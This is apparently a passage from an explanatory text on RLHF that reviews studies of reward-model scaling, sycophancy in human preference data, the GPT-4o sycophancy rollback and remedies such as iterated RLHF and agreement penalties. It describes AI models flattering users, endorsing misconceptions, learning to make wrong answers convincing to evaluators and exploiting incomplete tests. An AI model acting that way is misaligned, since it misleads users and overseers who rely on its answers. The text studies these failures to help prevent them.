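Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps. Their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from a gold model with 70 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model could reach by picking the best of up to 8,192 replies. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

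The theory behind this formula starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies. Even someone who knew which of those replies was best would gain little from having more of them, because the best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. According to the formula, another 500-fold increase in data, from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons, would add only about three-quarters as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

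The exact formula is uncertain, since $\ln M$ fits the smallest model's results almost equally well. But growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits much worse, so the returns clearly diminish. Aouad and colleagues also show that the policy's best distance from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so doubling the data justifies moving the policy only slightly farther.

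Both studies define the gold model as correct, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its supervisor but not the supervisor's own errors.

### When people prefer the agreeable answer

Supervisors' errors often have a pattern. For example, human judgments can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, in terms of 23 features. They then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

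They also compared persuasive replies that endorsed a misconception with replies that corrected it, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each endorsement as the most highly rewarded of 4,096.

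Scores have the same weakness as comparisons. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, who either read about a conflict with someone else or discussed one of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the advice about 9% higher in quality. Participants rated one chatbot at a time, so switching from comparisons to scores would not have removed the bias.

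More recent evidence suggests the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than these results imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing is often appropriate because the user is often right. They used an AI judge to measure how agreeable replies were in three sets of human comparisons. The last column covers only moral or relationship claims that the judge considered invalid.

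| Comparisons | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In Chatbot Arena, people judge replies to their own questions. Community Alignment collected its comparisons from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The contrast in the last column suggests that who judges and what they think their task is matter a great deal. It is also consistent with a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they hold any mistaken beliefs it contains. But the three datasets differ in too many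 other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture.

Checking whether raters agree would not reliably reveal bias in their judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, just as supervisors who use the same outdated handbook make the same mistake.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Optimisation can turn a slight preference for agreement into near-certain agreement. Suppose a customer wrongly believes the return limit is 60 days. The starting policy agrees with her 20% of the time, and supervisors prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies get a reward 0.41 higher than correcting ones.

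The best policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the drift penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 58, which raises the odds from 1:4 to about 14:1, so the policy agrees with the customer 94% of the time. If supervisors had preferred the agreeing reply only 40% of the time, agreement would have fallen to 0.4%.

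Shapira and colleagues found both effects in real reward models. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average reward. As $n$ grew, picking the highest-reward reply out of $n$ made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. An average over all questions could therefore hide a serious problem with some of them.

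### Do policies learn to mislead their judges?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. For the questions about stories, they trained one policy with a reward model that predicted human verdicts on single answers and another with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For the programming problems, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

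Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Where the policy was wrong both before and after training, evaluators became more likely to accept its answer, and the effect was similar for all three training signals. For questions about a story, the acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% with the reward model trained on verdicts on individual answers, and from 47% to 70% with the one trained on comparisons. For programs, where training used automatic tests, it rose by 18 percentage points.

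However, a later critique casts serious doubt on what caused it. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the original code cut the stories so short that the policy could not answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could not identify the right answers either. Under these conditions, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

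The critics repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the version with a reward model trained on verdicts, or the training on programs, where the original code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

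The original study still shows that people with little time accept more wrong answers from a policy trained this way. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in GPT-4o

The critics accept that companies have produced misleading models by optimising for feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

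OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are absolute judgments. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

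We don't know how much the clicks contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the case shows that asking for absolute judgments doesn't protect a developer if those judgments measure approval.

It also shows how a test can have the same bias as the reward. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. Users who like agreement will approve of a sycophantic model both during training and in the final test.

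### What better judges can fix

If supervisors can't recognise the better output, one answer is to find more capable supervisors or give them more help. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect judge would help. They instructed a model to endorse misconceptions and had it write 4,096 replies to each one. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply that Claude 2's reward model picked as best was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth, this fell to about 25%.

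That is a large improvement, but better judgment can do no more than this here. A judge that always prefers the truth can fail only if none of the 4,096 replies is truthful, so the remaining 25% of failures must come from the policy. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation given to the reward model was much simpler and also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than the perfect judge did.

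Information may matter as much as expertise. In the critics' version of the story experiment, restoring the full text to both the policy and the reward model raised accuracy from chance to 72%. A support desk could show supervisors the relevant rule next to each draft, so they don't have to choose between 30 and 60 days from memory.

AI judges can help with the reading, but their instructions can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small Llama model with each version. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Developers should therefore test an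 AI judge's instructions on cases where the user is wrong.

### What fresh comparisons can fix

A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and optimisation leads the policy towards such outputs. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's replies, retraining the reward model and optimising again. DAgger applies the same principle by labelling the situations the learner reaches.

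In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on small models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the supervisor. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeded about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, but training on only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data.

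The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, while policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. So if the shop's policy learns to promise false refunds, collecting comparisons that penalise those promises may not be enough. Training may also have to restart from a version that didn't make them.

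Fresh comparisons can correct only the reward model's mistakes, not the supervisor's. Supervisors who like flattery would prefer flattering replies in every round.

### What checkable labels can fix

When a program can check an answer, the reward need not depend on what people find convincing. DeepSeek's large gains in mathematics came from such checks. But an incomplete check may achieve little, as Wen and colleagues showed with a reward for passing the two easiest of about 34 tests. Shapira and colleagues describe a bias in a program-checked reward as a fault in the specification, which developers can in principle find and repair. A bias in human preferences is harder to remove because a reward model that learns it is reproducing its data correctly.

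Developers can also combine the two. When the user's claim is false, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with it. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example of the 60-day limit, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the advantage that supervisors gave to agreeing replies. With the penalty applied, the policy goes back to agreeing 20% of the time.

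The researchers proved this result but didn't train a policy with the penalty. The penalty requires a reliable way to tell whether a claim is false and whether the reply endorses it. The shop can check a claim about its return limit against its rules, but it has no similar way to check whether a customer is right to be angry with her sister over the kettle. The model that detects agreement also becomes part of the reward, so the policy may learn to endorse false claims in ways the detector misses.
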